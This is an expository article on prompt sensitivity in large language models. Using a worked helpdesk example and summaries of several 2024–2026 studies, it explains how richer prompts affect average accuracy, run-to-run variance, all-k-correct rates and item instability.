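# Prompt sensitivity of large language models: how richer prompts change average accuracy and its spread across runs

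## Prompts, runs and the kinds of spread

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text a user gives it. The user's text is the prompt. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when the prompt changes, including in ways a human reader would hardly notice. People usually compare two prompts by their average accuracy and prefer the one that gets more answers right.

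Average accuracy doesn't show how much a prompt's results vary between runs. A longer, more careful prompt can raise the average and still make any single result less dependable. It can also make results more consistent or leave their spread unchanged, and published studies report all three outcomes. These findings are hard to interpret partly because researchers use "variance" for several different quantities, so the terms need to be defined first.

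### The helpdesk example

Suppose a company wants a model to sort 100 helpdesk messages into four categories: billing, login, fault and other. A supervisor has already labelled all 100 by hand, so anyone can check the model's answers against a fixed key. Tasks with such a key, including data extraction and multiple-choice questions, are called structured tasks. Writing a poem is not a structured task. The company might try any of these four prompts, each followed by the message.

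| Prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare | Sort this message into one category: billing, login, fault or other. |
| With a role | You are an experienced helpdesk agent. Sort this message into one category: billing, login, fault or other. |
| With explicit instructions | Sort this message into one category: billing, login, fault or other. If two categories fit, choose the problem the customer mentions first. Use "other" only if nothing else fits. |
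| With worked examples | Sort this message into one category: billing, login, fault or other. "My invoice has the wrong address" is billing. "The reset link never arrives" is login. |

A bare prompt states only the task and the input. A rich prompt adds at least one of a role, explicit instructions and worked examples, and in practice often includes all three. Role framing means telling the model who it is, and few-shot prompting means including several worked examples in the prompt.

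### From probabilities to an answer

A model generates its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, roughly four characters long according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. For each next token, the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

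The message "You charged me twice and now I can't log in" could belong to either the "billing" or the "login" category. For simplicity, suppose each category name is one token, and the bare prompt gives "billing" a probability of 60%, "login" 30%, "fault" 8% and "other" 2%. The same model, given the same prompt and message, will then answer "billing" about six times in ten and "login" about three times in ten. This variation is expected because the software draws each answer from that distribution.

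Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Dividing by a small *T* stretches the gaps between scores, so the leading token takes more of the probability. A large *T* shrinks the gaps. For the message above, the effect looks like this:

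| Temperature | billing | login | fault | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 44% | 31% | 16% | 8% |

The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so by convention the software always takes the token with the highest probability at that setting. A related setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens before the draw. The software adds up token probabilities, starting with the most probable token, until the total reaches a chosen figure, and keeps only the tokens counted so far. With top-p at 0.9, only "billing" and "login" would remain in the example.

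Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Users cannot switch this off on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's flagship, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The one-word answer then follows a long series of draws, each of which changes the probabilities of everything after it. Two passes over the same message can diverge early in the reasoning and end in different categories, even if the final draw in each is nearly certain.

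### Measuring a set of runs

Each of the 100 messages is an item. A run is one pass over all 100 items with the model, prompt and settings fixed, and its accuracy is the share of answers that match the key. Say the company makes seven runs with one prompt and gets 83, 80, 85, 72, 82, 84 and 81 correct.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of runs, 567 / 7 = 81. The median is the middle score when the runs are in order (72, 80, 81, 82, 83, 84, 85), which is 82. The one bad run, at 72, pulls the mean below the median.

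For the spread there are three common measures, and they can disagree a good deal:

- The range is the highest score minus the lowest, 85 − 72 = 13 points.
- The interquartile range covers roughly the middle half of the runs. The middle of the three scores below the median is 80, the middle of the three above it is 84, and the difference is 4 points. (Some software interpolates between scores and gets 3.)
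- The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean. Subtract 81 from each score, square the results and add them up, which gives 112. Divide by one less than the number of runs, 112 / 6 ≈ 18.7, and take the square root: about 4.3 points. The 18.7 is the variance in the statistician's strict sense.

If the bad run of 72 had scored 79 instead, the range would fall from 13 to 6 and the standard deviation would halve to about 2.2, but the interquartile range would stay at 4. A prompt that fails badly once in seven runs can therefore have the same interquartile range as one that never does. The range, by contrast, depends only on the highest and lowest runs. Adding runs can never narrow it, so a range from 50 runs is not comparable with a range from five.

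None of these measures show which items the model got right, so two runs with the same score can differ on many items. If two runs both score 82 on 100 messages and make their 18 errors on entirely different messages, 36 messages are right in one run and wrong in the other.

### Run spread, wording spread and differences between models

Run spread is how much accuracy differs between runs of the same prompt, as in the seven scores above. Nothing the user can control changes between runs.

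Wording spread is how much accuracy differs between prompts that say the same thing in different words or formats. "Sort this message into one category" and "Which category does this message belong to?" ask for the same thing, but a model may do better with one of them. *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling* (Flandre, Daumas and Giabbanelli, 2026) cites an experiment by Macilenti and colleagues on matching concepts between two models of a domain. Recall (the share of true matches that the language model found) ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across seven versions of the prompt. Some of that gap may not come from wording alone, because a rephrased objective can also lead the model to break the job into smaller steps.

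The remaining source of difference is the model itself. A company that moves its prompt to another provider's model, or to a newer version of the same model, may see accuracy change even if the prompt stays the same. Flandre and colleagues compared models from five providers on combining causal maps (diagrams of what causes what) and found significant differences both between models and between versions.

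A prompt can do well on one of these and badly on another, as the invented numbers in this table show. Each prompt has three wordings, and each wording has three runs.

| Correct out of 100 | Bare prompt | Prompt with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1, three runs | 74, 75, 76 | 78, 84, 90 |
| Wording 2, three runs | 81, 82, 83 | 79, 85, 91 |
| Wording 3, three runs | 88, 89, 90 | 77, 83, 89 |
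| Average of all nine runs | 82 | 84 |
| Run spread (range within a wording) | 2 | 12 |
| Wording spread (range of the three averages) | 14 | 2 |
| Wording 1 on a newer model version, average | 76 | 73 |

The prompt with instructions has the higher average, and its wording hardly matters. But it is much less repeatable than the bare prompt, and it loses 11 points when the model changes. Which prompt is more reliable depends on how the company will use it. If the company will run one fixed text every night, run spread matters most, and the bare prompt in its third wording is the obvious choice. If fifty employees will each type their own version, the prompt with instructions is safer.

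The table also shows how easily an experiment can confuse the two kinds of spread. Suppose a researcher runs each wording of the prompt with instructions a single time and gets 90, 79 and 89. The wording spread appears to be 11 points, but the true figure is 2. The rest is run spread, which one run per wording is not enough to detect. Flandre and colleagues found a similar problem in their own field. Studies either made no repeat runs or did not justify the number they made, so a published result may be one draw from a distribution of unknown width.

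### Why identical requests can give different answers at temperature 0

Researchers have often set temperature to 0 so that the software always picks the most probable token, which should make repeated runs identical. In practice, the results still vary. Google Cloud describes responses at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible.

It also offers a seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random draws, but Google Cloud promises only a best effort to repeat a response.

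One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. It computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because 100.8 rounds up. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model performs billions of such additions, and graphics processors split them among many units working in parallel, so their order can vary. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and all the later text depends on that token.

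To use its hardware efficiently, a provider processes many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch can affect how the processor divides up its sums, and so the order in which it adds numbers and how it rounds the results. The same helpdesk message may therefore produce slightly different scores at a quiet hour and a busy one, and the sender cannot see or control the batch size.

Expert routing can add to the effect. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Each expert can take only a limited number of tokens at a time, so a token's route can depend on the other tokens in the batch. Flandre and colleagues list this among the reasons such models are not fully deterministic at temperature 0, along with parallel computation and the floating-point rounding differences just described.

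A change of model can also be mistaken for randomness. On 8 October 2026, Google retired gemini-3.7-flash and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash (Google, 2026). Google announced the change, but a program that uses the old name still gets answers, now from a different model. A researcher who makes five runs before such a switch and five after it may record the difference between the models as run spread. Some model names are aliases from the start, such as gpt-5.6, which OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes as an alias for gpt-5.6-sol. Using exact model names and recording the date of each run helps researchers avoid confusing model changes with run spread, but a provider may still change a model without announcing it.

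### Temperature settings on current models

Users can no longer set temperature to 0 on several of the leading hosted models. Anthropic tells developers to leave temperature and top-p out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2, as on the previous version, Fable 5.1. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, temperature must be 1.0 or absent for that version. The restriction goes back to Claude Opus 4.7, the first Opus model to return an error for any temperature other than the default. Anthropic also tells developers who relied on temperature 0 for repeatable output that it "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

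In OpenAI's GPT-6 family, developers can set temperature only if they set reasoning effort to "none", which switches reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so temperature is unavailable on them.

Google's handling of temperature has changed between models. Its general documentation still explains the setting and recommends starting at 1.0. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that values below 1.0 may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a temperature value but ignores it, according to a Google migration guide that the developer Schmalbach describes in a blog post. For an experimenter, this is arguably worse than an error message. Google also redirected gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash in October, so a program that requests the older model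 at temperature 0 may now be running at the default without any sign of it.

Users who run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines can still set the temperature and control batching. On hosted models that have withdrawn the temperature setting, some spread across runs is unavoidable, and the prompt is one of the few things users can still adjust. Anthropic recommends using prompts to guide Claude Opus 5 now that its sampling settings are gone.

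## How average accuracy and spread can rise together

An item success rate is the probability that the model answers a given item correctly on a single try with a given prompt. In the helpdesk example, the model answers "billing" about six times in ten for the message about a double charge and a failed login, so if the supervisor labelled that message "billing", its item success rate is about 0.6. Each of the 100 messages has its own rate, and a new prompt can raise some rates and lower others. Average accuracy and run spread depend on these rates in different ways, so one change of prompt can raise both.

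### The variance of a run

Score each answer 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p*ᵢ now stand for the success rate of item *i*. Over many tries, the item's score averages *p*ᵢ. A correct answer, which has probability *p*ᵢ, lies 1 − *p*ᵢ above that average. A wrong answer, which has probability 1 − *p*ᵢ, lies *p*ᵢ below it. The variance is the average squared distance:

*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)² + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ² = *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

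A run's accuracy is the average of *n* such scores, so its mean is the average of the success rates. Now suppose the items are independent, meaning that a mistake on one message makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. Their variances then add up, and dividing the total score by *n* divides the variance by *n*²:

mean accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ *p*ᵢ

variance of accuracy = (1/*n*²) Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

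In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive this variance for AI agents that repeatedly attempt a fixed set of tasks. The tasks can have different success rates, and the run scores don't have to follow a bell curve. The key assumption is independence, which can fail badly.

A prompt raises average accuracy and spread together when it turns items the model always gets wrong into items it sometimes gets right. An item that the model always gets wrong or always gets right adds nothing to the variance, because its result is the same in every run. An item adds 0.25 at a success rate of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99.

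### Three prompts for the same 100 messages

Suppose that with the bare prompt the model gets 40 easy messages right every time and 60 hard ones wrong every time. The company then writes a rich prompt with a role and some instructions. The model now gets each hard message right half the time, but the extra text occasionally causes a mistake on an easy one. After some revision, the prompt works well on nearly every message.

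| | Bare prompt | Rich prompt | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of each easy message (40) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Success rate of each hard message (60) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Average accuracy | 40% | 68% | 96.6% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0 | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Share of messages correct on all 10 of 10 tries | 40% | 24% | 72% |

For the rich prompt, the easy messages contribute 40 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 1.9 to the sum and the hard ones 60 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15. Dividing the total of 16.9 by 100² gives a variance of 0.00169, so the standard deviation is 0.041, or 4.1 points. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the hard messages, where the prompt helped. The rich prompt is still the better choice for total score, because even a run three standard deviations below its average would score about 56%, compared with the bare prompt's 40%.

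The better prompt has a higher average again, but a much smaller spread. The closer an item's success rate is to 0.5, the more variance it adds. A prompt that lifts the hard messages from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore increases the spread, while one that lifts them from 0.3 to 0.7 leaves it unchanged, and one that lifts them from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces it. Different starting success rates may explain why researchers report opposite effects of richer prompts.

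Average accuracy alone doesn't determine the spread either. If *m* is the average accuracy and *v* is the variance of the success rates across items, the formula becomes

variance of accuracy = (*m*(1 − *m*) − *v*)/*n*.

If a model always gets the same 68 of 100 messages right and the other 32 wrong, its accuracy is 68% in every run. If it instead has an independent 68% chance of getting each message right, its average accuracy is still 68%, but the standard deviation across runs is 4.7 points. For 100 independent messages, the standard deviation is largest when each has a 50% chance of being answered correctly, so it cannot exceed 5 points, whatever the prompt.

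Real tests can come close to the all-or-nothing case, in which each problem passes on every run or fails on every run. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. With the more detailed prompt, an average of 79.7% of problems per model passed on all five runs or failed on all five. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly equal pass rates, 54.1% and 53.3%, but their average *p*(1 − *p*) was 0.087 and 0.042, which corresponds to standard deviations of about 3.0 and 2.1 points if the 99 problems are independent. Most of the models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and at a higher temperature fewer problems would probably pass on every run or fail on every run.

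### Getting the same message right every time

The last row of the table shows the all-k-correct rate, the share of items that the model answers correctly on every one of *k* repeated tries. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents that handle customer-service requests, introduced it under the name pass^k. If repeated tries at an item are independent of each other, the probability of *k* correct answers is *p*ᵢ multiplied by itself *k* times, and the rate is the average over items:

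all-k-correct rate = (1/*n*) Σ *p*ᵢᵏ.

With the rich prompt, an easy message has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of ten correct answers in a row, and a hard one has about a 0.1% chance. So about 24 messages out of 100 get ten correct answers, down from 40 with the bare prompt, although average accuracy rose by 28 points.

The small loss on the easy messages causes all of this drop. If they had stayed at 1, the all-10-correct rate would still be 40%, and the standard deviation would be 3.9 points instead of 4.1. Most of the spread comes from the hard messages, where the rich prompt makes results unpredictable, but that is better than failing every time. The rich prompt also makes results on the easy messages slightly less reliable, which barely affects the spread but is a loss for anyone who depended on those results.

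Averages can also hide such losses in practice. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on 104 banking-support tasks before and after further training, rather than with different prompts. Average success rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the observed success rate fell on 28 tasks. Some of those drops are probably noise.

The choice of *k* can reverse the ranking of two prompts. The rich prompt scores higher than the bare one for two tries in a row, 51% against 40%, and is still slightly ahead for three, at 42%. From four tries onward, the bare prompt scores higher. Results at *k* = 10 matter little to a company that processes each message once, but they might matter to one that answers the same question for many customers.

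Average accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate the all-k-correct rate. Raising the rich prompt's 68% to the tenth power gives 2%, far below the correct 24%, because the easy messages come out right ten times in a row much more often than an average message would. Estimating each item's rate from a few tries can also introduce error. Suppose a message comes out right 8 times in 10, and the company wants the chance of five correct answers in a row. The estimator in *τ-bench* divides the number of ways to pick five of the eight correct tries by the number of ways to pick five of all ten, which gives 56/252 ≈ 22%. Simply raising the observed rate to the fifth power gives 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. As Milletarì and Kundu explain, this shortcut is too high on average, because chance fluctuations in the observed rate raise its fifth power more than they lower it.

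Caching can break the assumption that repeated runs are independent. If a provider stores an answer and returns it for identical requests, ten runs may be one answer copied ten times. Zhou and colleagues list caching and drift in the provider's service as threats to their model of repeated runs, but they did not check for either.

### Run spread and item instability

Testing on more items reduces the spread across runs. Suppose the company tests on 10,000 messages with the same mix of easy and hard ones. If the items are independent, the rich prompt's standard deviation falls from 4.1 points to 0.41. The score then barely varies between runs, even though the model still has only a 50% chance of getting each hard message right.

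Item instability is the chance that an item is right in one run and wrong in another, averaged over the items. A single item can be right then wrong or wrong then right, so its probability is 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, use the average of this quantity, (2/*n*) Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), to predict how many of a model's decisions will change when the surrounding items change. In the helpdesk example, item instability is 0 for the bare prompt, 34% for the rich prompt and 6.5% for the better one. These values are the same with 100 messages or 10,000. The formula requires the two runs to be independent, but not the items.

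Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 software problems. One agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. But it solved 15.5% of them in all of five tries, and 52.9% in at least one of five.

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of AI agents that use scientific simulation software, shows an equally clear contrast between run scores and single items. Over four runs, GPT-5.1 was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on 118 of 200 items (59%), while its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Four runs also miss some unstable items, because an item with a success rate of 0.5 has a one-in-eight chance of producing the same result all four times.

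In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure the same property as outcome consistency, where higher is better. It is the average of (2*p*ᵢ − 1)², which equals 1 minus twice the item instability. The rich prompt would score 0.32 and the better prompt 0.87. The bare prompt would score a perfect 1 despite being wrong about 60 messages, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which they define to also include properties such as robustness to rewording.

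A low temperature can remove instability without removing errors, so it is a poor remedy even for models that still accept the setting. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chances of answering each question correctly are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every chance above 0.5 becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The average is still 50%, but the model gets the same half of the questions wrong every time. In practice, accuracy can also fall. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, with a simpler agent framework, lowering DeepSWE-preview's temperature from 1.0 to 0 cut its accuracy from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the standard deviation stayed at 1.0 point.

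### Repeating the test on new messages

The bare prompt's standard deviation of 0 applies only to repeat runs over the same 100 messages. Suppose the company draws 100 new messages at random for each run, from a large supply that is 40% easy and 60% hard. One draw might contain 46 easy messages and the next 35, and the bare prompt's accuracy would vary with the number of easy messages.

A randomly drawn message has probability *m* of a correct answer, so the variance of a run is now *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*. The standard deviations become 4.9 points for the bare prompt, 4.7 for the rich prompt and 1.8 for the better one. The bare prompt was the most repeatable of the three and is now narrowly the least. This calculation is valid only if the messages are drawn independently at random, and those in a hand-picked test set usually aren't.

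Miller splits the variance of a score in the same way, into one part from the choice of questions and another from randomness in the model's answers. Repeat runs reduce only the second part. Confusing the two makes error bars too wide or too narrow. When Zhou and colleagues treated five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results, the typical interval was about twice as wide as it should be for those 99 problems and about half as wide as it should be for new problems of the same kind.

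### When one mistake spoils a whole run

Now suppose the company saves money by putting all 100 messages into a single request. The request includes the earlier rule to choose the problem the customer mentions first. In eight runs out of ten, the model applies the rule correctly and scores 90%. In the other two, it picks whichever category comes first in the prompt's list, makes this mistake on 60 messages, and scores 30%. With the bare prompt, which lacks the rule, the model always scores 70%.

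The rich prompt's median is 90% and its mean is (8 × 90 + 2 × 30)/10 = 78%, both higher than the bare prompt's. Its interquartile range is 0, even though one run in five scores 40 points below the bare prompt.

The variance formula above is badly wrong here because the items are no longer independent. The full version has another term, where *X*ᵢ is the score of item *i*:

variance of accuracy = (1/*n*²) [Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cov(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ)].

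The covariance of two items is the probability that both are correct minus the product of their success rates. It is zero for independent items and positive for items that tend to go wrong together. In the example, 30 messages are always right, 10 are always wrong, and 60 have a success rate of 0.8. The individual variances of those 60 add up to 60 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 9.6. Because the 60 are always all right or all wrong together, each pair has a covariance of 0.8 − 0.8² = 0.16, and the 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs add another 566.4. The total variance is 576, so the standard deviation is 24 points. If the 60 messages went wrong independently at the same rate, the standard deviation would be 3.1 points.

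Even weak correlations between items matter, because there are so many pairs. If 100 items each have a success rate of 0.5 and every pair has a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation rises from 5 points to about 12. Adding more items of the same kind cannot bring it below 11 points. The all-k-correct rate and item instability are averages over single items, so they stay the same whether mistakes fall in the same runs or in different ones, and neither would reveal the company's two bad runs.

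Putting many items in one prompt can link them without any dramatic misreading. Xie and Alanwar had models judge 2,000 items in groups of 25. Shuffling the groups changed 11% to 22% of decisions for five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on two tasks, detecting harmful comments and grading short answers. Renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction changed far fewer. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts in a reply with verdicts from another group changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Overall agreement with human labels stayed close to that of one-at-a-time grading, so a check of average performance would have missed the problem. On star ratings, a much easier task, only about 3% to 4% of decisions changed. The items therefore affect each other, but a model's influence on its own later answers could raise or lower the spread across runs.

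Sending each message in its own request removes this link, but others can remain, such as a change of model between two runs or a multi-step procedure in which an early mistake carries through to the end. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that the simple formula requires separate randomness for each question. Random draws during answering normally meet that condition, but the random seed for training a model doesn't, because it affects every answer the model gives.

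### How many runs it takes to measure spread

A few runs are often enough to compare averages. In the 100-message example, three runs of the rich prompt would estimate its mean accuracy with a standard error of about 2.4 points, easily small enough to distinguish 68% from 40%. But three runs give almost no information about spread. The statistics software company GraphPad publishes a table of 95% confidence intervals for a standard deviation, as multiples of the observed value. The last column below applies those multiples to an observed standard deviation of 4.1 points.

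| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | If the observed value is 4.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.29 times | 2.1 to 26 points |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 times | 2.5 to 12 points |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 times | 2.8 to 7.5 points |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.39 times | 3.2 to 5.7 points |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 times | 3.6 to 4.8 points |

Comparing the spread of two prompts is harder still. With three runs of each, one standard deviation must be more than six times the other for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. With ten runs of each, it must be about twice the other. Finding no significant difference in variance with three runs per prompt is therefore weak evidence that the spreads are similar.

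These intervals assume that the run scores are independent and normally distributed. That is reasonable for about a hundred independent items, if a fair number of them are uncertain. The normality assumption fails for the prompt that scores either 90% or 30%. Three runs of that prompt have a 51% chance of all scoring 90%, which gives an observed standard deviation of 0. Even with ten runs, there is an 11% chance of seeing no 30% score.

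When items are independent, item-level results give a much more precise estimate of the variance across runs than a handful of run scores do. A researcher can estimate *p*(1 − *p*) for each item and put the average into the variance formula. Wang compared the two methods in a simulation of five runs on 100 items, each with a 50% chance of being answered correctly. The estimate from the five run scores had about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimate, so its typical error was more than 20 times as large.

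The item-level estimate leaves out the covariance term, though, so it will be too low if mistakes tend to occur in the same runs. Comparing it with the standard deviation of the run scores is a rough test for such shared mistakes. In the simulator test, the reported standard deviation is 4.1 points, above the maximum of 3.5 points for 200 independent items at any accuracy. But the reported figure comes from only about four runs, so chance could easily explain the excess.

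## Experiments that add prompt parts and repeat each run

The most direct way to test whether a richer prompt changes the spread is to add parts to a bare prompt and run each version several times on the same items. Researchers have done this with clinical comments, student essays, medical advice, exam questions and programming problems. Many of them mainly studied accuracy and repeated their runs to get a steadier average, so they often report the spread in a table with little comment. In a few cases, those tables support a different conclusion from the one in the text.

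### Adding a role, steps and examples

Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, tested how well ChatGPT could sort short comments from Stanford Hospital staff into themes. Staff could type a comment after an alert brought doctors and nurses together because a patient's risk score had passed a threshold. Category 1 comments give a reason for the patient's decline, such as low blood pressure. Category 2 comments describe what the care team did, such as starting comfort care after a talk with the family. A human coder independently sorted the same comments, and the researchers treated those labels as the correct answers.

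The baseline prompt only told ChatGPT to put each comment into one of the themes. The researchers then tried three additions, alone and in combination: a role with some context (an expert in coding clinical text, reading comments from a hospital alert), step-by-step instructions, and example comments with their correct labels. They ran each of seven prompts three times, on 70 comments from Category 1 and 40 from Category 2.

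Their measure is Cohen's kappa, which shows how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of labels that match, and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance given how often each coder uses each label, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The baseline prompt matched the human coder on 53 of 70 Category 1 comments, or 75.7%. Its kappa of 0.67 implies that about 26% of the comments would have matched by chance, since (0.757 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.67.

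| Prompt | Category 1: mean kappa (range) | Category 2: mean kappa (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.67 (0.66–0.68) | 0.42 (0.38–0.44) |
| Role and context | 0.75 (0.74–0.77) | 0.73 (0.69–0.78) |
| Steps | 0.64 | 0.49 (0.46–0.50) |
| Steps, role and context | 0.71 (0.68–0.76) | 0.48 (0.43–0.52) |
| Examples | 0.72 | 0.57 (0.57–0.58) |
| Examples and steps | 0.72 (0.70–0.73) | 0.59 (0.58–0.60) |
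| All parts | 0.76 (0.74–0.80) | 0.60 (0.58–0.63) |

Two entries have no range, presumably because all three runs gave the same rounded kappa. The original also has a misprint for role and context in Category 2, where Jeong and colleagues give 31 matches out of 40 but a percentage of 72.5%, which would be 29 matches. A kappa of 0.73 fits 31 matches (77.5%) much better, because kappa cannot exceed the share of matching labels.

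In Category 1, the prompt with all the parts raised kappa from 0.67 to 0.76 and widened the range from 0.02 to 0.06. In Category 2, role and context alone raised kappa from 0.42 to 0.73 and widened the range from 0.06 to 0.09. Examples alone raised kappa only to 0.57, but the three runs were almost identical.

The role and its context seem to widen the range. In the table, six pairs of prompts differ only in whether they include role and context, and the range is wider with them in all six. Examples tend to narrow the range. Six pairs differ only in the examples, and five of these have a narrower range with examples. A pattern across six pairs is better evidence than any one pair, although all the pairs in a category use the same comments.

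The differences are small in absolute terms. One comment changes kappa by about 0.02 in Category 1 and 0.03 in Category 2, so the spread in Category 1 widens from about one comment to three. With three runs per prompt, the standard deviations of two prompts would have to differ roughly sixfold for the difference to be statistically significant. The gap between role and context (0.09) and examples (0.01) in Category 2 appears larger than that, but it is the most extreme of 21 possible pairs, and the 0.01 is rounded and could be nearly 0.02.

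A later step in the same study suggests that the three runs made the prompt look more reliable than it was. The researchers chose role and context as their final prompt for Category 2 and applied it to a random fifth of the comments. Kappa was 0.58, far below the worst of the three earlier runs. If this was a new sample, the drop shows how much kappa depends on the choice of comments. If it was the same 40 comments, the spread across runs is much larger than the first three runs suggested. Kappa rose to 0.78 after the researchers discussed the disagreements with ChatGPT.

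Kappa depended more on how the comments were given to the model than on most of the prompt changes. Pasting the comments into the chat as plain text gave kappas of about 0.6 to 0.7, while uploading them as a spreadsheet gave 0.2 to 0.4.

### More detailed grading instructions

According to goal-setting theory in psychology, people perform more consistently when their goals are more specific. *The Limits of Goal-Setting Theory in LLM-Driven Assessment* (Kumar, 2025) tested whether the same is true of ChatGPT. ChatGPT graded 29 written descriptions of a software system on a scale from 1 to 5, six times with each of four prompts. The plainest prompt gave only the question and what a solution should contain. The others added a model solution, a rubric (a list of grading criteria), or both.

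This experiment has no answer key. Kumar compared the runs with each other, so kappa here measures repeatability, not accuracy. The six runs make 15 pairs, each with its own kappa. The kappa is weighted, so a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

| Added to the prompt | Mean kappa between runs | Standard deviation of the 15 kappas |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.822 | 0.068 |
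| Model solution | 0.748 | 0.056 |
| Rubric | 0.825 | 0.068 |
| Rubric and model solution | 0.765 | 0.073 |

The mean kappa between runs measures how repeatable the grades are. Adding a model solution to the prompt lowered it from 0.822 to 0.748, while adding a rubric made almost no difference. Kumar concludes that more specific prompts leave the variance unchanged, because the four standard deviations of kappa do not differ significantly (p = 0.685), but these only measure how much the agreement varies from one pair of runs to another.

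This is better read as evidence that one kind of extra material made results less repeatable and another did not. The reported p-value of 0.018 for the model solution overstates the strength of that evidence, because the test treats the 15 pairs of runs as independent even though each run appears in five of them. It is also impossible to tell whether the less repeatable grades were better or worse.

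### When a model starts giving answers it used to avoid

In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) used 45 real symptom descriptions from a website where people ask doctors questions. Two physicians had agreed that 2 cases needed emergency care, 30 needed a non-urgent appointment, and 13 needed only self-care. Ten OpenAI models answered each case ten times with each of three prompts, for a total of 13,500 answers.

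The default prompt defined the three options and asked for an answer. The recognition-primed prompt was based on a theory of how experienced people make quick decisions. It told the model to look for a typical case like this one, imagine carrying out the usual decision, and check whether it would work. The data-frame prompt told the model to form an interpretation, look for details that did not fit, and weigh alternatives.

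Average accuracy was 63.3% with the default prompt, 67.6% with the recognition-primed prompt and 66.7% with the data-frame prompt. Kopka and Feufel measured repeatability with Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two sets of labels. They treated the ten repeats as ten coders, so kappa measures how much the repeats agree with each other, whether or not they are right. The median kappa across models was 0.766 with the default prompt, 0.717 with the recognition-primed prompt and 0.751 with the data-frame prompt. They describe the variability as similar.

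The results for single models look quite different. This table lists them from the most to the least repeatable under the default prompt.

| Model | Accuracy (%): default | Recognition-primed | Data-frame | Fleiss' kappa: default | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 0.963 | 0.777 | 0.658 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 0.926 | 0.742 | 0.775 |
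| GPT-5.1 Instant | 64.0 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 0.895 | 0.644 | 0.620 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.0 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.839 |
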